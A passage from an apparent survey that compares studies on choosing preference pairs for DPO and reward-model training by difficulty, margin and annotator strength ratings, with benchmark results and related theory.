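In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) got better results by dropping the hardest pairs. To measure difficulty, they split a dataset in half at random, trained a model with DPO on each half, and recorded its loss on each pair in the other half. They repeated this three times and averaged each pair's losses to get what they call its *validation loss*. Four models learned 300 test pairs in much the same order across 40 training runs, so the difficulty ranking reflects something stable about the pairs.

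Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did better when trained on only the easier pairs in a dataset than on all of them. The training used the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback (about 61,000 pairs) or the easiest 60% of a smaller dataset from Argilla. The order of the pairs made little difference, so the benefit came from leaving the hard ones out. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's, dropping the harder half of UltraFeedback raised Mistral-7B's win rate from 12.5% to 28.9% and Llama-3-8B's from 15.5% to 25.3%.

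Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity. In support, they found that the best share of the Argilla data to keep rose with model size, from 64% at 3 billion parameters to 71% at 7 billion and 81% at 14 billion. However, dropping half the pairs lowered Mistral's score on a test of school mathematics from 30.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.5%, partly because its answers no longer followed the required format. Keeping 60% of the pairs brought the score back to 28.6%.

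Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend keeping the kind of pairs that Gao and colleagues discard. They calculate g for every pair with a model already trained with DPO, and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest values. A small g means a high loss.

Across four datasets, reward models trained on the selected pairs were 1.3 to 4.0 percentage points more accurate on a standard benchmark than models trained on a random 10%. They beat models trained on the full dataset in only one of the four cases. Language models trained with DPO on the selected pairs had win rates 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than those trained on random pairs, after correcting for the judge's bias toward long responses. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so any one of these small win-rate gains could be due to chance, but the selected pairs did better than random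 pairs in every comparison.

### Using the pairs without the comparison

In UltraFeedback, an AI model scores each response, and the higher-scoring response in a pair is labeled as preferred. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat a pair as harder when its two scores are closer. They trained a model with DPO on three sets of 5,000 pairs, and the closer the scores within the pairs, the worse the model did.

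Their explanation is *likelihood displacement*, a side effect of DPO. The loss depends only on how the two responses' probabilities change relative to each other. Suppose both start at 4%, and training lowers the preferred response to 2% and the rejected one to 0.5%. The loss falls, although the model is now less likely to give the response people preferred. This can easily happen when the two responses are similar, because lowering the probability of one tends to lower the other's too.

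Pang and colleagues therefore use DPO only for pairs with wider margins. For the 7,387 pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.5, they use *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model to reproduce the preferred response and ignores the rejected one. Compared with ordinary DPO, this raised Llama-3-8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% to 14.4%, but lowered its win rate on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, from 20.4% to 16.6%.

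The benefit was limited to pairs with the narrowest margins. When the researchers also moved pairs with margins of up to 1 to supervised fine-tuning, the length-corrected win rate fell to 6.5%, and at margins of up to 1.5 it fell to 3.8%. Pairs with moderately small margins were apparently more useful as comparisons. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use the choice between the two responses, so its success with the narrowest pairs shows only that the preferred responses were worth imitating. If two responses are almost equally good, imitating the rejected one might have worked about as well.

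All three studies trained on UltraFeedback and tested on AlpacaEval 2, and Pang and colleagues also reran Gao and colleagues' method. The length-corrected win rates were:

| Study | Change in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | All pairs → easiest 50% (Llama-3-8B) | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| Pang and colleagues' rerun | The same | 9.4% | 8.9% |
| Qi and colleagues | Random 10% → hardest 10% (Tulu 3 8B) | 17.5% | 18.4% |
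| Qi and colleagues | All pairs → hardest 10% (Tulu 3 8B) | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| Pang and colleagues | All pairs with DPO → supervised fine-tuning for the narrowest margins (Llama-3-8B) | 9.4% | 14.4% |

The studies used different judges, so their win rates can't be compared directly, but the changes in win rate can. The largest apparent benefit of dropping hard pairs was not reproduced in the rerun after correcting for length, although the uncorrected win rate still rose from 16.8% to 30.4%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer responses, which probably accounts for part of this rise. When Pang and colleagues started from a version of Llama-3-8B that already followed instructions well, dropping hard pairs gave a length-corrected win rate of 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for ordinary DPO. A drop that large suggests that the method depends heavily on the training settings.

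### What makes a pair hard

Neither method based on g isolates near-ties. Qi and colleagues justify theirs by noting that the model's prediction is least certain when g is zero, but they rank pairs from the most negative g upward. If the model's scores contradict at least 10% of the labels, they contradict the label of every pair selected. Gao and colleagues' hardest pairs are also mainly ones where the scores contradict the label, because a near-tie has a loss of only 0.69.

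Careless labels are more common among choices that contradict a clear preference. Suppose annotators answer 4% of pairs at random and otherwise follow the noisy-rational model. If the true gap in log odds is 4, they choose the worse response about 3.7% of the time, and more than half of those choices are careless. At an exact tie, only 4% of choices are careless. Removing the examples with the highest loss would therefore remove many bad labels, while removing near-ties would remove few.

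It would also remove honest but surprising answers, which biases the estimated preferences. If the landlord threw away half of the tenant's refusals at 300 euros, the estimated balance point would fall from 200 to about 165 euros. Choosing pairs before anyone labels them avoids this problem.

Gao and colleagues doubt that bad labels explain their result. They reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs, and this didn't prevent the drop in performance. But the test rules out only the possibility that most of those labels were wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversing every label would make 70% wrong. Their examples suggest that some of the labels are wrong. In one of the three pairs with the highest validation loss, the prompt asks for punctuation. The rejected response just adds it, while the preferred one also rambles about the scenery of the Pacific coast.

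The capacity experiment is also inconclusive. A larger model may be able to learn from harder pairs, as Gao and colleagues argue, or it may be better at ranking mislabeled pairs last, so that removing them discards fewer good pairs. An experiment with corrected labels could distinguish between these explanations.

One of Qi and colleagues' results fits the idea that the very hardest pairs are worse for training than the merely hard ones. On SHP, a dataset of 385,000 human preferences, a reward model trained on the hardest 5% of pairs reached 62.8% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for the hardest 10% and 70.1% for all the data. But they didn't train a model on a random 5%, so the 62.8% could be low just because the training set was small.

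Difficulty for a model also differs from difficulty for a person. In one of the moderately hard pairs in the Argilla data, the prompt is to add 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012, and only the preferred response is correct. Anyone with a calculator would choose confidently, but the sum is hard for a small language model. Conversely, a model can learn to predict which of two equally good poems a particular AI rater will score higher. Validation loss therefore measures neither the utility gap for people nor how hard they find the comparison.

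The case for near-ties based on Fisher information doesn't apply to AI raters' labels when a program just picks the higher of two scores. In the noisy-rational model, choices reveal the size of a gap because people choose inconsistently when it is small. The program, however, produces the same label whether the scores differ by half a point or five points. A near-tie therefore reveals only the order of the two responses if the scores are accurate, as it would with a perfectly consistent tenant, and its label is close to a coin toss if they are inaccurate.

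AI labels can't fully explain the conflict, because Qi and colleagues' method also beat random selection on two datasets of human preferences, by 1.7 points on SHP and 2.5 on one from Anthropic. The experiments show that the order of the pairs isn't the main reason dropping hard ones helps, and that a pair's contribution depends on the training objective. But they can't separate the effects of bad labels from those of limited model capacity, or pairs that people find nearly tied from pairs that are difficult for the model. To do that, researchers would need several people to judge each pair, preferably more than once, since annotators can contradict themselves. The researchers could then train models on equal numbers of near-ties, clear choices and contradicted labels.

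### Telling the model how strong a preference is

A developer can change how the loss treats pairs instead of dropping them. A simple version assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong. Gao and colleagues tried this with an assumed label accuracy of 60% and got about the same results as with ordinary DPO. Other methods use more information about each pair.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, use annotators' reports of how strongly they prefer a response, from 1 (slightly) to 3 (strongly). In the main version of their method, they replace g in the loss with

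(g − τk)/q,

where k is the reported strength, τ is a constant and q is a noise scale for the prompt. Subtracting τk asks for a wider gap when the preference is stronger. With τ and q both set to 1, a pair with a gap of 2 has a weight of 0.27 if the preference is slight and 0.73 if it is strong. The scale q plays the role of 1/β and makes the loss less sensitive to the gap on noisier prompts.

A single choice reveals almost nothing about the size of the gap between two responses, so a rating of how strongly the annotator prefers one adds information, and possibly a lot. To check this, Khorasani and colleagues set aside one annotator's judgment at a time in HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several people judge each pair. When the remaining annotators agreed on a response but preferred it only slightly, the absent annotator agreed with them 96.4% of the time. When they preferred it strongly,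 the absent annotator agreed 100% of the time. The ratings therefore predict agreement, at least where the other annotators are unanimous, but they don't show whether a strong preference reflects a wide gap or little noise.

The noise scale has a weaker basis. The researchers train five auxiliary models, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and calculate g for the remaining prompts. A small network then learns to predict from the prompt how g differs from the margin τk. A high q may mean that annotators were unsure or that the auxiliary models did badly.

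In principle, knowing the margins could let us determine q. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, each with a strength of 1. The reward gaps for the first two pairs must add up to the gap for the third, but the margins don't, because all three are equal. If we knew the three values of (g − τk)/q exactly, this mismatch would determine q. If people preferred A to C with a strength of 2, the margins would add up too, and q could be anything. Khorasani and colleagues prove a general version of the condition for determining q, and find that only 12 of the 22,756 training prompts in HelpSteer3 meet it. They therefore don't claim that q measures annotators' noise.

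Implicit rewards add up over the words of a response, so differences in length can also distort q. The researchers correct for this by dividing each implicit reward by the length of the response. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer3 and had a reward model compare its responses with those from ordinary DPO on 800 prompts:

| Changes to DPO | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|
| Strength margins | 54.8% |
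| Strength margins and noise scale | 55.8% |
| Strength margins and length correction | 56.6% |
| All three | 65.3% |

The noise scale added about one point without the length correction and about nine with it. This is consistent with the researchers' proof that variation in length can be mistaken for noise, but each figure comes from a single training run, so the size of the interaction is uncertain. The benefit also required labels that most preference datasets lack.

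### Why clear preferences can speed up learning

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove that learning is faster when preferences are clear, which seems to contradict the result that near-ties are the most informative. Their *margin condition* limits how often the best response to a prompt is nearly tied with another. The share of prompts on which it wins with a probability of at most ½ + t must be no more than

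c × t^(α/(1−α)),

where c is a constant and α is between 0 and 1. When α is close to 0, near-ties can be common. When α is ½, the limit shrinks in proportion to t, and as α approaches 1, near-ties all but disappear.

They measure success by *regret*, the average reward lost by picking the response with the highest estimated reward instead of the best one. Under the margin condition,

regret ≤ constant × (squared error in the rewards)^(1/(3 − 2α)).

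Without the condition, the exponent is 1/3, so cutting the squared error to a hundredth cuts the upper bound on regret to about a fifth. With the condition, the same reduction in error cuts the bound to a tenth if α is ½, and almost to a hundredth if α is close to 1.

An error in the rewards matters only if it changes which response gets the highest reward. Suppose the landlord recommends flats using an estimate of 250 euros for the tenant's balance point, when it is actually 200. The recommendation is wrong only if the saving is between 200 and 250 euros, so the error does no harm if such offers never come up.

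The theorem therefore takes the error in the rewards as given and limits how much harm it can do. Fisher information concerns the earlier question of how many answers it takes to make the error small. Luo and colleagues also give a bound on the error itself. In the Bradley–Terry model, this bound has p(1 − p) in the denominator, like Sun and colleagues' bound, so it gets worse when rewards are far apart. Widening the largest gap from 2 to 4 in log odds makes the bound about six times as large through that factor alone. Ideally, the rewards would be learned from close comparisons and then used for decisions with clear answers.

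The theorem also doesn't justify deleting near-ties from the training data. Its condition concerns the prompts for which the model will have to pick a response, and deleting training pairs doesn't make those prompts any clearer.

Luo and colleagues interpret one of their simulations as support for filtering out ambiguous pairs. They replaced the true choice probabilities in 10–80% of the comparisons with random ones between 40% and 60%, and regret rose with the share replaced. But many of these pairs had wide gaps in true reward, and the simulation made choices between them almost random. Real near-ties would have had probabilities close to 50% without the replacement, so the result shows the harm done by choices that are noisy for reasons other than closeness in value.
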